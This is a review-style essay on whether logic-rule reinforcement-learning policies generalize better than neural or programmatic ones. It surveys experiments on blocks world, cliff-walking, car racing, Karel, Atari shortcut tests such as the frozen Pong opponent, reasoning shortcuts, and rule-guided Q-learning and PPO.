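The network had also never had the chance to move e. In UNSTACK with five blocks, e sits on top of the column and must move before any other block can, but no training episode contained that move. A network with this input was almost certain to fail that test, so its failure is weak evidence about neural networks in general. The rearranged starts are a fairer test because they involve only familiar blocks. The more likely problem there is that the network trained from a single starting state and seldom met any other arrangement once it had found the three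 moves that solve UNSTACK.

In cliff-walking, the input was only the agent's two coordinates, not the size of the grid. The rules receive the size as background knowledge, written as last(4) for the training grid and last(6) for the 7 by 7 grid. This matters on the square directly above the training goal, where the correct move is down. On the 7 by 7 grid, the same coordinates lie above the cliff, and moving down ends the episode. A policy that depends only on coordinates, whether it consists of weights or rules, must act the same way in both cases, so it cannot do well on both grids.

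The returns fit this account closely. The best route on the training grid takes six moves. On the 7 by 7 grid, those six moves lead into the cliff, for a return of -1 - 6 × 0.02 = -1.12, and the network averaged -1.122 with a standard deviation of 0.006. On the 6 by 6 grid, its mean of -0.934 and standard deviation of 0.578 match an agent that walks into the cliff about nine times in ten and otherwise reaches the goal. Jiang and Luo remark that the network seems only to have remembered the best routes. They are probably right, but rules without the fact last(6) could not have found the new edge either.

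### Wider experience in the windy version

The windy version of cliff-walking hints at the effect of experience. The network there had the same two inputs and trained from the same single starting square, yet it did nearly as well as possible from the three new ones.

| New start | Network, no wind | Network, wind | Rules, wind | Optimum, wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | -0.980 | 0.836 | 0.726 | 0.837 |
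| top right | -0.980 | 0.919 | 0.834 | 0.920 |
| centre | -0.917 | 0.859 | 0.672 | 0.868 |

A likely explanation is that the wind made the network train on more of the grid. Without wind, the short route along the second row is safe. With a 10% chance of a downward gust at each step, an agent crossing the three squares above the cliff has a 27% chance (1 - 0.9³) of being blown over it, and an agent that kept to this route would average only about 0.34. The network averaged 0.649 in training, so it must usually have taken a higher path, where gusts pushed it from row to row.

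Gusts during the test cannot explain the scores. They would eventually blow a stuck agent down the right-hand side to the goal, but too slowly, because a return of 0.919 from the top right corner allows only about four moves.

Still, this is an inference from averages. The direct test would be to train the network without wind from many different squares, but Jiang and Luo trained it from only one. Weltevrede and colleagues came closer to isolating the cause in their four-room grid. They trained the same kind of network on the same 40 starting states and varied only how long it kept taking random actions, from the first 50,000 steps of training up to all 500,000. Across 100 training runs per setting, longer exploration raised the share of reachable states in which the policy acted optimally, which is the effect that would be needed to explain the windy result.

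The network still failed completely on the larger windy grids. More training on the 5 by 5 grid could hardly have helped, because an agent cannot learn there where the edge of a 7 by 7 grid is.

### Re-running the comparisons with programs

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) examined the same question on a larger scale in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. A programmatic policy is a short program written in a restricted language, with conditions and sometimes loops. Four earlier papers had found that such programs perform much better in new environments than neural policies do. Rajabpour and colleagues used the same tasks but trained the networks differently.

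One of the tasks is TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the policy reads 29 sensors and controls steering and acceleration. In 2018, Verma and colleagues had found that networks lapped the training track faster than programs but crashed on new tracks, where the programs finished. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the speed itself was the problem. The reward at each moment was

β · V cos θ - |V sin θ| - V |d|

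where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, d is the distance from the centre line, and β was 1. Since V appears in every term, driving faster pays as long as β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. For a car on the centre line, that holds up to an angle of 45 degrees. With β = 0.5 it holds only up to about 27 degrees, so speed becomes costly much sooner when the car is out of line, as it easily is in a sharp turn.

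The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds. The last column is the share of cautious networks that completed the new track.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | |
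| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

These percentages leave out the networks that never learned to complete a lap of their training track. Only 13 of 30 learned to do so on G-Track-1, and 4 of 15 on Aalborg. About 10 of the 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 could therefore drive G-Track-2, whereas all three of Verma and colleagues' programs could. The experiment shows that a network of this kind can transfer, and it suggests that the programs succeeded partly because they drove slowly. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would also fail on new tracks if they were better at maximising the original reward, but they did not test this.

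The results are more striking in Karel, a family of tasks in which a simulated robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues trained programs and networks on 8 by 8 or 12 by 12 grids and tested them on 100 by 100 grids. The programs used simple local tests, such as whether the square ahead is clear. One network received the whole grid. Another received only the results of the local tests and had an LSTM, a component that learns what to remember from earlier steps. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain fully connected network the results of the local tests and the robot's last action.

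| Task at 100 by 100 | Program | Network, whole grid | LSTM, local view | Plain network, local view and last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The plain network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. A local view stays much the same however large the grid is, so a strategy such as following the right-hand wall of a maze works at any size. The input also includes the last action because the local view can be ambiguous. On a staircase, for example, the robot receives the same observation going up as going down.

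The local view cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM had it too. The LSTM averaged only 0.13 on the small StairClimber grids, so its main problem there was learning the task at all. Rajabpour and colleagues also searched 216 combinations of training settings, and in three of the tasks they trained from every possible placement of the robot and its goal. The new network had a simpler design, careful tuning and broad training as well as the local view, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. The people who designed the programs' language had also chosen the local tests, and the network benefited from that choice as much as the programs did.

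Neither programs nor networks did clearly better on the parking task. A car has to leave a space between two parked cars, and the test spaces are tighter than the training ones (11 to 12 units instead of 12 to 13.5). Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 programs with Inala and colleagues' 2020 method, along with 15 networks, and tried each from 100 starting states. The networks solved 86% of the training cases and 18% of the test cases, while the programs solved 26% and 16%. Two of the programs, but none of the networks, solved all 100 test cases. The programs' success rate fell far less than the networks', largely because it was already low in training.

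### A maze that favours programs

Rajabpour and colleagues still think programs have a real advantage, but that the usual benchmarks are too easy to reveal it. They argue that programs should do better on tasks that call for a data structure such as a stack or a queue, which is hard for neural networks to learn.

Their example is a sparse maze with corridors two squares wide, so the agent cannot just follow a wall and has to keep track of where it has been. They generated the program with FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly proposes and revises code. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores outwards from the start and keeps the squares still to visit in a queue. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20 by 20 training mazes and 100 by 100 mazes. A network with a GRU, another kind of learned memory, scored 0.09 on the training mazes and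 0.11 on the larger ones.

This comparison has the kind of fault that Rajabpour and colleagues criticise in the rest of the paper. They introduce the maze as a task in which the agent senses only the squares around it, but the program reads the full map of the walls and the position of the goal, and plans the entire path before the first step. The language model had also very likely seen breadth-first search in its training data. The network could not solve even the small mazes, so its score on the large ones mainly reflects how well it learned the task, rather than how well its learning transfers. The program's result comes from a single run. The argument about data structures may well be right, but a fair test would have to give the program and the network the same view of the maze.

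### Networks that treat all objects alike

These re-runs all concern programs, not logic rules. A fair baseline for logic rules would be a network that takes logical atoms as input and has no weights reserved for particular objects.

Dong, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Logic Machines*, describe a network of this kind. It stores each predicate as a table of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry per object for a predicate such as clear and one entry per ordered pair for a predicate such as on. Each layer computes new tables from the previous ones. For a pair of objects x and y, the calculation is

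new(x,y) = σ( MLP( p₁(x,y), p₁(y,x), p₂(x,y), p₂(y,x), … ) )

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the existing predicates, MLP is a small neural network, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The same small network, with the same weights, handles every pair.

Two other operations connect tables of different sizes. One copies a property of x to every pair that contains x. The other turns a table of pairs into a table of single objects by taking either the largest value over y, which corresponds to "for some y", or the smallest, which corresponds to "for every y". To find which blocks are clear, the network can compute "y is not on x" for all pairs and then take the smallest value over y.

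A trained Neural Logic Machine therefore runs on any number of blocks, as lifted rules do, and renaming the blocks changes only the names in its output. What it has learned is stored in its weights, and Dong and colleagues leave extracting readable rules to future work.

Their blocks world is harder than Jiang and Luo's, since the agent has to turn any arrangement into any other and earns a positive reward only when the two match. Training started with 2 blocks and moved up to 12 as the agent passed a series of exams. The trained network completed every test with 10 and 50 blocks, taking an average of 12 and 84 moves respectively. However, only four of the ten training runs passed the final exam. A memory network, whose input identified each object by a unique number, solved none of the tests.

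Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, modified this design so that people can read the result. They replaced the small neural networks with soft versions of "and" and "or". A soft "and" multiplies two weighted averages of the available predicates:

new = ( Σₚ wₚ P ) · ( Σₚ vₚ P )

The weights in each sum add up to 1, and the training schedule gradually concentrates them on a single predicate. Afterwards, a program keeps only the largest weight in each sum, which leaves an ordinary logic formula. For the ON task, the simplified formula was

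move(X,Y) ← (goalOn(X,Y) or isFloor(Y)), not on(X,Y), top(X)

It allows any top block to move to the floor, and the right block to move onto its goal as soon as both are free.

Zimmer and colleagues also trained their design without forcing it into readable form, so the two versions can be compared for transfer. Readability did not raise the success rate on either of the two tasks compared here, and it lowered it considerably on one. On the full blocks world, the unreadable version trained on 2 to 12 blocks and solved every test with 10 and with 50. Zimmer and colleagues could not get a readable policy for this task from reinforcement learning, but they got one by imitation, from demonstrations with 7 blocks. It also solved every test with 10 and with 50 blocks, in slightly fewer moves with 50. When the task was to find a path through a network of points, the unreadable version succeeded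 every time with 10 points and with 50, while the readable version succeeded in 72.8% of cases with 10 points and 24.4% with 50.

Zimmer and colleagues also reused the three block tasks from 2019, so their study is the closest to a matched re-run of the logic-rule tests. They trained the policies on four blocks and then tested them on the usual five altered versions. The table shows the average return over those five versions. The last column shows the average optimal return, with an apparent error in the STACK figures corrected.

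| Task | Rules of 2019 | Neural Logic Machine | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| STACK | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| ON | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.896 |

A policy stored in a network's weights thus transferred perfectly from four blocks to seven, and did slightly better than the rules. It trained on a fixed four-block problem, so the transfer did not require training on varied problems either.

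This shows that a policy can transfer in these tasks without consisting of explicit rules. It does not show that any network would succeed with the right inputs, because a Neural Logic Machine is built to treat all objects the same way. It seems fair for a defender of lifted rules to reply that the network succeeds for the same reason the rules do. Zimmer and colleagues did not test Jiang and Luo's plain network with atoms as inputs, and they did not repeat the cliff-walking task.

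Results from graph neural networks, which pass information between objects that appear in the same atom, support the same conclusion. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) trained such networks on problems with 4 to 7 blocks. The policies solved all 23 test problems that required one tower of 8 to 17 blocks, and all 26 that required several towers and used up to 20 blocks. On the 16 single-tower problems for which a planner could find the shortest solution, the policy trained with the standard algorithm took 478 moves in total, compared with a minimum of 476.

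How they chose training states also bears on the argument about experience. They drew each state at random from all states reachable in the training problems, instead of following the agent along its own path. On a task of carrying balls between rooms, performance got worse as they tried longer paths.

The networks did not do this well everywhere. In a delivery task with trucks and aeroplanes, the best version solved 17 of 22 problems, often by very long routes. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) maintains that deep policies do not usually generalise as well as symbolic ones. Ståhlberg and colleagues attribute most of the networks' failures to relations that graph networks cannot express, and could fix these failures by supplying extra predicates. *Learning General Policies From Examples* also points out that some symbolic learners share this limit, because the language they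 build their features from is no more expressive.

### The same atoms for ordinary networks

In *GALOIS*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) did give atoms to ordinary networks, though on different tasks. Their own system learns logic rules within a program outline that people wrote, using a method based on differentiable inductive logic programming. In the tasks, an agent on a grid has to find keys, open doors and reach or collect something. Cao and colleagues trained two versions of each neural agent, one given the raw status and location of the objects and one given the same atoms as the rules. The table shows the results on the largest test grids for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm.

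| Task | Training grid | Test grid | PPO, raw input | PPO, atoms | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8 by 8 | 20 by 20 | 0.211 | 0.768 | 0.966 |
| BoxKey | 8 by 8 | 20 by 20 | 0.124 | 0.874 | 0.987 |
| UnlockPickup | 6 by 6 | 18 by 18 | 0.032 | 0.899 | 0.977 |
| MultiRoom | 8 by 8 | 20 by 20 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.519 |

Changing only the input closed between 74% and 92% of the gap between the network and the rules in DoorKey, BoxKey and UnlockPickup. Cao and colleagues note that this contradicts Jiang and Luo's conclusion about neural agents and changes in size, and attribute the difference to how the state is represented.

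Part of the remaining gap between PPO with atoms and the rules was already present in training, so transfer doesn't explain it. In UnlockPickup, PPO with atoms was 0.075 behind the rules on the training grid and 0.078 behind on the largest one. In BoxKey, its shortfall was smaller on the large grid than in training. In MultiRoom, it barely learned the task during training. DoorKey was the only environment where it started nearly level with the rules (0.958 against 0.963) and then fell behind as the grid grew.

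Changing the task itself had a very different effect. In BoxKey, the agent normally has to open a box to get the key. Cao and colleagues put the key outside the box, so the best plan was to ignore the box. PPO fell from 0.714 to 0.126, while the rules scored 0.976. Judging by its training return, this was the version of PPO with atoms. In UnlockPickup, they removed the key and left the door open. PPO fell from 0.826 to 0.098, while the rules scored 0.983.

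The learned rules send the agent to the box only if it has no key and sees none. In training, opening the box and seeing the key always happened together, so a policy could use either as the signal to leave the box alone. The rules used the key, and the collapse of the network's score suggests that the network used something else.

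## The case that symbolic agents also learn shortcuts

In BoxKey, two cues coincided throughout training, and the learned rules relied on the one that still worked after the change. Logic rules don't guarantee that outcome. Some researchers argue that an agent with an explicitly symbolic policy can still choose the right action for the wrong reason, because relying on either of two cues that always occur together earns the same reward.

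A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training even though the task does not depend on it. Neither the training return nor a test in the same environment reveals a shortcut. To detect one, the experimenter has to change the environment so that the cue no longer predicts the right action, then check whether the return falls.

More varied training does not help if every variant contains the same coincidence. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CoinRun, where earlier researchers found that agents had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. As long as the coin is always at the end, training on thousands of new levels cannot teach an agent which of the two is the goal.

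### Following the wrong paddle in Pong

The best-documented shortcut in a symbolic agent comes from Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and ranges from -21 to 21.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found shortcuts in agents they call SCoBots. These agents choose an action in three stages. An extractor lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed functions then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed, and a decision tree uses these relations to pick an action. To produce the tree, a small neural network first learns from reward to play using the same relations, and an algorithm called VIPER then builds the tree to imitate the network.

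On nine Atari games, SCoBots played at least as well as networks that learn from images, and people can trace each decision a SCoBot makes through its decision tree. In Skiing, for example, a SCoBot steered right because its signed distance from the left flag was more than 15 pixels, which is a sensible reason.

In Pong, the tree chose its move by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball up and down with a slight delay. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation above 99%, so an agent that copies the opponent's paddle ends up almost exactly where it would if it tracked the ball. The ball also flickers on screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable signal.

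To check this, they hid the opponent but let it keep playing. The scores of both the SCoBots and the image-based networks fell to the level of random play. But hiding an object gives the agent an input it has never had before, which could lower its score by itself. Freezing the opponent is a cleaner test because every object stays visible.

The code of the Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* changes games by overwriting values in memory while they run. To freeze the opponent, it compares the ball's current position with its previous one. If the ball is moving towards the agent, it resets the opponent's paddle to the height at which the paddle hit the ball. The opponent therefore stands still while the agent is getting into position, and moves again after the agent returns the ball.

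Neural agents trained with PPO on ordinary Pong averaged 16.0 in that game but -12.6 when the opponent was frozen. Agents trained on the altered game from the start reached 18.1, so the change had not made the game harder to learn. The first group failed because they relied on the opponent as a cue, and it had stopped moving.

The symbolic design made the repair simple. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the resulting SCoBots could play both the ordinary game and the version with the hidden opponent. The image-based networks had the same fault, but the usual diagnostic tool, an importance map that highlights the parts of the image that influence a decision, did not reveal it. The map marked the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable.

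### Would a learned rule avoid the paddle?

The SCoBots' shortcut probably arose in the neural network, and the tree copied it. The Pong case therefore shows that symbolic inputs and a readable policy do not prevent shortcuts. It isn't direct evidence about agents that learn weights for logic rules, such as Jiang and Luo's.

There is still good reason to expect the same problem. Suppose the experimenter supplies a predicate for each kind of object and another, aboveMe, for things higher than the agent's paddle. The candidate rules would then include

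```
up() ← ball(X), aboveMe(X)
up() ← opponent(X), aboveMe(X)
```

Both rules are lifted and have two atoms in the body, so a preference for short, general rules cannot decide between them. In ordinary Pong they would recommend the same move nearly all the time and so earn nearly the same return. If the ball flickers, the second rule may even earn slightly more. This weakens Evans and Grefenstette's suggestion that one can simply keep the rules with the lowest training error, because here the rule that does best in training could be the wrong one.

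An experimenter who knows Pong could leave out the predicate for the opponent. The agent would then avoid the shortcut because of the experimenter's knowledge, not because its policy consists of rules.

### Why test on easier games?

Blüml and colleagues extended the memory-editing method to many more games in their 2025 study of simplified Atari games. Their collection contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games, and they tested agents on 17 of them. The main text mentions both 30 and 32 variations, but the appendix lists 32.

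Earlier studies had often tested agents on harder versions of a game. A drop in score is then hard to interpret, because the agent may have learned the right thing but be unable to cope with the extra difficulty. Difficulty can't explain a drop when the altered game is easier, so most of the changes remove an obstacle or affect only appearances. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, all the cars stop. In Frostbite, the floating ice blocks that the player jumps between line up and stay still. In Space Invaders, the protective shields sit three pixels further to the right, which people often don't notice.

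The agents included six that learn from images with neural networks: DQN, M-DQN, C51, i-DQN, PPO and IMPALA. The object-based agents included neural networks that received images with the background masked out, a neural network that received a list of object properties, and SCoBots. All the agents trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and then played 30 episodes of each version.

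To check that the altered games were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited volunteers online for 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 more, and then played an altered version for 15 minutes. According to the appendix, 160 people finished the study and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another.

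They measured how much each player's score changed relative to random play:

change = [ (M′ - R′) - (M - R) ] / |M - R|

Here M is the player's score in the original game and R is the score of a random player. M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the altered game. A result of -100% means the player has become no better than random.

In Pong, random play scores -20.6 both in the original game and against the frozen opponent. When the opponent was frozen, PPO fell from 18 to -15, losing 85% of its lead over random play, while the volunteers rose from -15.2 to -12.2, increasing their lead by 55%. These percentages show whether players lost ability they had before, not who plays better. Against the frozen opponent, PPO scored only about three points below the volunteers.

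The table shows some of the scores before and after the change.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → -15 | 9 → 6 | -15 → -12 |
| Freeway | all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing | player's boxer turns red | 99 → -1 | 94 → -3 | -3 → -1 |
| Space Invaders | shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
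| Seaquest | no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

### How the agents compared

Every type of agent did worse on the altered games overall. SCoBots' performance fell least, by about 20% overall and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games in the human study. The volunteers in that study improved on 13 of the 15. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, and neither change obviously simplifies the game.

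The object-based agents coped well with changes of colour but mostly not with changes to the gameplay. In Boxing, the network that received images with the background masked out scored 94 in the original game, 80 when its boxer turned red, and -53 when the two boxers swapped places. A list of objects removes shortcuts that depend on incidental details of the image, but it keeps the correlations between objects, such as the one between the ball and the opponent's paddle.

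SCoBots kept the largest share of their performance when the games were altered, but IMPALA's results complicate any simple ranking of symbolic agents above neural ones. IMPALA, which is purely neural, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games, yet its average on the altered games stayed above the level of an expert human. In Breakout, for example, its score dropped from 303 to 76 when the paddle and the ball turned red, but the expert scores only 30.5 in the original game.

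IMPALA also lost only three points against the frozen opponent in Pong, so a neural agent does not have to depend on the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA was more robust because of how it collects experience and updates its policy. But IMPALA also used a more complex network than most of the other agents, and the study did not separate the effects of these factors.

These results concern agents that each trained on a single game, not the general-purpose models of late 2026.

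### Not every drop reveals a shortcut

Some of the largest drops are weaker evidence than they look. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys. Delfosse and colleagues found that an agent earns more in total by staying at the bottom and punching than by climbing, so removing the monkeys removes its main source of points. The agent did what the reward encouraged, though not what the game's designers intended, and did not mistake one cue for another.

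The 2024 *HackAtari* experiments support this reading. PPO agents trained from the start on Kangaroo without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, while human players averaged 12,200. The altered game is easy for someone who knows the aim is to reach the joey, but an agent that learns only from points gets little help discovering this aim. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the joey, their SCoBots completed the level.

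The frozen opponent in Pong and the red boxer are much better evidence, because the agent can still earn points in the same way as before. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475, although the aliens were still there to shoot.

The comparison with people also has limits. The volunteers always played the altered version last, after more practice, and could adapt to it over 15 minutes, while the agents could not learn during the test. People could also read about the game beforehand. The example page for Freeway describes the aim, the scoring and the change ("All cars are stopped"). The human study is good evidence that most of the altered games were easier for people, but weaker evidence about how people and agents compare when both meet a change with no warning and no chance to learn.

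In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. This allows changes that memory editing could not make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. They tested PPO agents on 15 games, and the agents again lost points on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. They acknowledge that some changes alter the game's aim or best strategy, which makes the results ambiguous, and they recommend reporting different kinds of change separately.

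### The missing test of learned rules

None of the agents in the 2025 study had learned first-order rules, which are rules with variables, like those of Jiang and Luo. Blüml and colleagues mention Jiang and Luo's system and its successor NUDGE as examples of policies that transfer to different numbers of objects, but they did not test either on the altered games. The robustness tests in *JAXtari* used only PPO. The Atari evidence about learned rules is therefore indirect. It shows that an agent can learn a shortcut even when it receives an accurate list of objects, but it is unknown how often a rule learner would do so.

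Rules could plausibly do better on some of these changes. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) lists a set of 16 rules that NUDGE uses to play Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies, rescues divers and surfaces for air. One rule makes the submarine fire left if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth.

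Ten of the 16 rules apply only when an enemy or a missile is visible. If the enemies disappeared, those ten would have no effect, but the six rules about divers and air would still work. The policy might therefore cope with the change that reduced PPO and IMPALA to zero, though only a test on the altered game could settle this. It might also do badly, because the diver rules apply only when a diver is already close by.

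Emunds and colleagues tested a related design on simplified games. Their agent, NEXUS, has several neural skills, such as fighting enemies or rescuing divers, and a top level that chooses which skill to use at each moment. In one version, the top level is a neural network. In another, it is a short list of rules, such as surfacing when oxygen is low. A third version uses rules to narrow the options and a network to choose among them. All three receive the same object descriptions and train their skills on the same rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of the top level fairly well.

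The researchers then removed all the threats from Seaquest and Kangaroo and measured progress towards the goals in the game manual. In Seaquest, both versions with rules did better than they had in the original game. In Kangaroo, the version that used only rules did somewhat worse, while the mixed version held up well. The version with a neural top level was less robust. Emunds and colleagues attribute these results to the rules switching off skills that the simplified game no longer needs.

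However, a language model wrote these rules from the game manual, and people checked and adjusted them. The experiment shows that suitable rules can protect an agent when a game changes. It gives little evidence about whether an agent that learns its rules from reward, by trial and error, would find suitable ones, because the manual states the purpose of the game, which may not be clear from the reward.

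### Right answers from wrong concepts

In Pong, the SCoBots' symbols were accurate, including the one for the opponent's height, but the agents should not have relied on that height. A system can also fail earlier, by learning a symbol that does not mean what its name suggests. This can happen when a neural network learns to turn images into concepts and fixed logic turns those concepts into an answer.

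Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut: the system gives correct answers although it has linked its concepts to the wrong things. Their main example is a self-driving car with two rules:

```
stop ← pedestrian
stop ← red_light
```

The network learns from camera images labelled only with the correct decision. Suppose it learns to report a red light whenever there is either a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops every time it should. If c stands for the true concepts in a scene, α(c) for the concepts that the network reports, and K for the rules that turn concepts into a decision, then any network with

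K( α(c) ) = K(c)

for every training scene makes no mistakes in training. The labels therefore cannot show which of these networks has learned the right concepts.

The error appears when the rules change. Suppose a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road. When someone steps out in front of the car in an emergency, the network detects a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on. The new rule is correct, but it relies on a concept the network never learned. The car's explanations were also wrong from the start, because they would give a red light as the reason for stopping when the car had stopped for a person.

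According to Marconato and colleagues, the risk depends on the rules, how many different situations the training data cover, what the network can learn, and the quantity training minimises. Labelling the concepts directly would help, but these labels are usually unavailable. In the example, even one image labelled as showing a pedestrian and no red light would count against the faulty network.

Jiang and Luo's system avoids this problem for its input atoms because its state encoder is hand-written. Systems that learn their concept definitions, such as *GRAIL*, lack this protection.

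Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns systems that learn from labelled examples, so applying its findings to reinforcement learning involves some extrapolation. The problem could well be worse in reinforcement learning, because a reward usually gives less information about a situation than a label does, and often arrives many steps later. An agent could then learn a correct lifted rule and still fail in a new environment, if its state encoder treats two things as one and the new environment requires telling them apart.

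## The case for transferring rules as partial guidance

The tests so far mostly measure how well a policy performs in a changed environment without further training. A more modest position is that the rules don't have to solve the new environment alone if the agent can keep training there. They are worth transferring if they speed up that training, or if some other part of the agent can be reused unchanged.

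Gaps in the rules then matter less. Rules from a grid with one key may not cover everything that can happen on a grid with four, but they can still point the agent towards a key and then a door. This help is most valuable when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives none until it completes the whole task. An agent that starts by acting at random may rarely complete the task, and until it does, it learns nothing from the reward.

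### Rules that steer deep Q-learning

*Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Veronese, Farinelli and Meli, 2026) builds this idea into deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s,a), the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With probability ε, which starts high and falls during training, the agent explores by picking an action at random. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimate.

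Their version changes both kinds of choice. At each step, a logic program computes which actions the rules derive from the current state. When the agent explores, it gives those actions a weight of ρ and all others a weight of 1 - ρ, then divides each weight by the total to get a probability. ρ represents the experimenter's confidence in the rules, and was 0.8 in the main tests. If there are five actions and the rules derive one of them, that action's probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5 instead of 0.2. If no rule applies, all five are equally likely.

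When the agent is not exploring, it multiplies each Q-value by

kₐ = 1 + ε · wₐ

where wₐ is again ρ or 1 - ρ. At ε = 0.3, the factor is 1.24 for an action that the rules derive and 1.06 for any other, so the rules can tip a close decision but not overturn a clear one. (This only works if Q-values are positive. With the step penalties of cliff-walking, it could push the agent away from the very action the rules derive.)

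The tests used two grid worlds in which completing the task earns between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and anything else earns 0. In DoorKey, which Cao and colleagues also used, the agent needs the key that matches the door's colour before it can reach the goal. In OfficeWorld, it delivers items or visits rooms in order, and the episode ends if it steps on a decoration. The rules came from earlier papers by other researchers, whose systems had learned them on simpler versions of the tasks. One DoorKey rule, from a 5 by 5 grid with a single key, is

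pickup(X) ← key(X), samecolor(X,Y), door(Y), notcarrying

On an 8 by 8 grid, the guided agent did about as well as ordinary deep Q-learning with one key and earned more than twice as much with two or four. On a 16 by 16 grid, it was the only agent with an acceptable return with one or two keys, but every method did badly with four. The guided agent also had the highest average return in both OfficeWorld tasks. Working out the rules added no more than about 5% to the training time.

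Veronese and colleagues also varied ρ on the 8 by 8 grid with four keys. The agent did worse when ρ was 0.5 or less and when it was close to 1. By the formulas above, a value of 0.5 gives every action the same weight, so the rules have no effect, and lower values steer the agent away from the actions the rules suggest. The drop near 1 is harder to interpret. Veronese and colleagues attribute it to the limited accuracy of rules from simpler tasks, but an agent that explores almost nothing except what the rules derive may also learn too little about other actions.

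In DoorKey, ε never fell below 0.3, so the rules were still influencing the agent when training ended. Its final return therefore does not show how well the network would have done without them.

### Two versions for policy gradients

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) adapts the approach to PPO in two ways. One version changes how the agent samples actions. It multiplies the network's probability for each action that the rules derive by 1 + λε, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. λ is the trust in the rules, and ε falls to 0 during training, so the agent ends up running ordinary PPO. At full strength the multiplier is 2, which raises a probability of 0.2 to 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.33.

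The other version leaves the sampling alone and adds a term to the quantity that training optimises. It first turns the rules into a reference policy, using the same kind of weighting as the Q-learning version. PPO normally limits how far one update can move a probability from its previous value. The new term sets a similar limit relative to the reference policy:

L_sym = E[ min( r · A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A ) ],  r = π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)

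Here A is the advantage of the action, and clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the reference policy gives a probability of 0.5 to the action that the rules derive and 0.125 to each of the others. If an action turns out well, the term raises its probability, but only as far as 0.6 for the derived action and 0.15 for any other. The rules therefore affect how firmly the agent adopts an action that has already worked, but do little to make the agent try it.

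The results largely fit this difference. In DoorKey, both versions reached high returns on the 8 by 8 grids, but the loss version took longer. On the 16 by 16 grid with four keys, only the sampling version came close to the best possible return within the 100 million training steps allowed.

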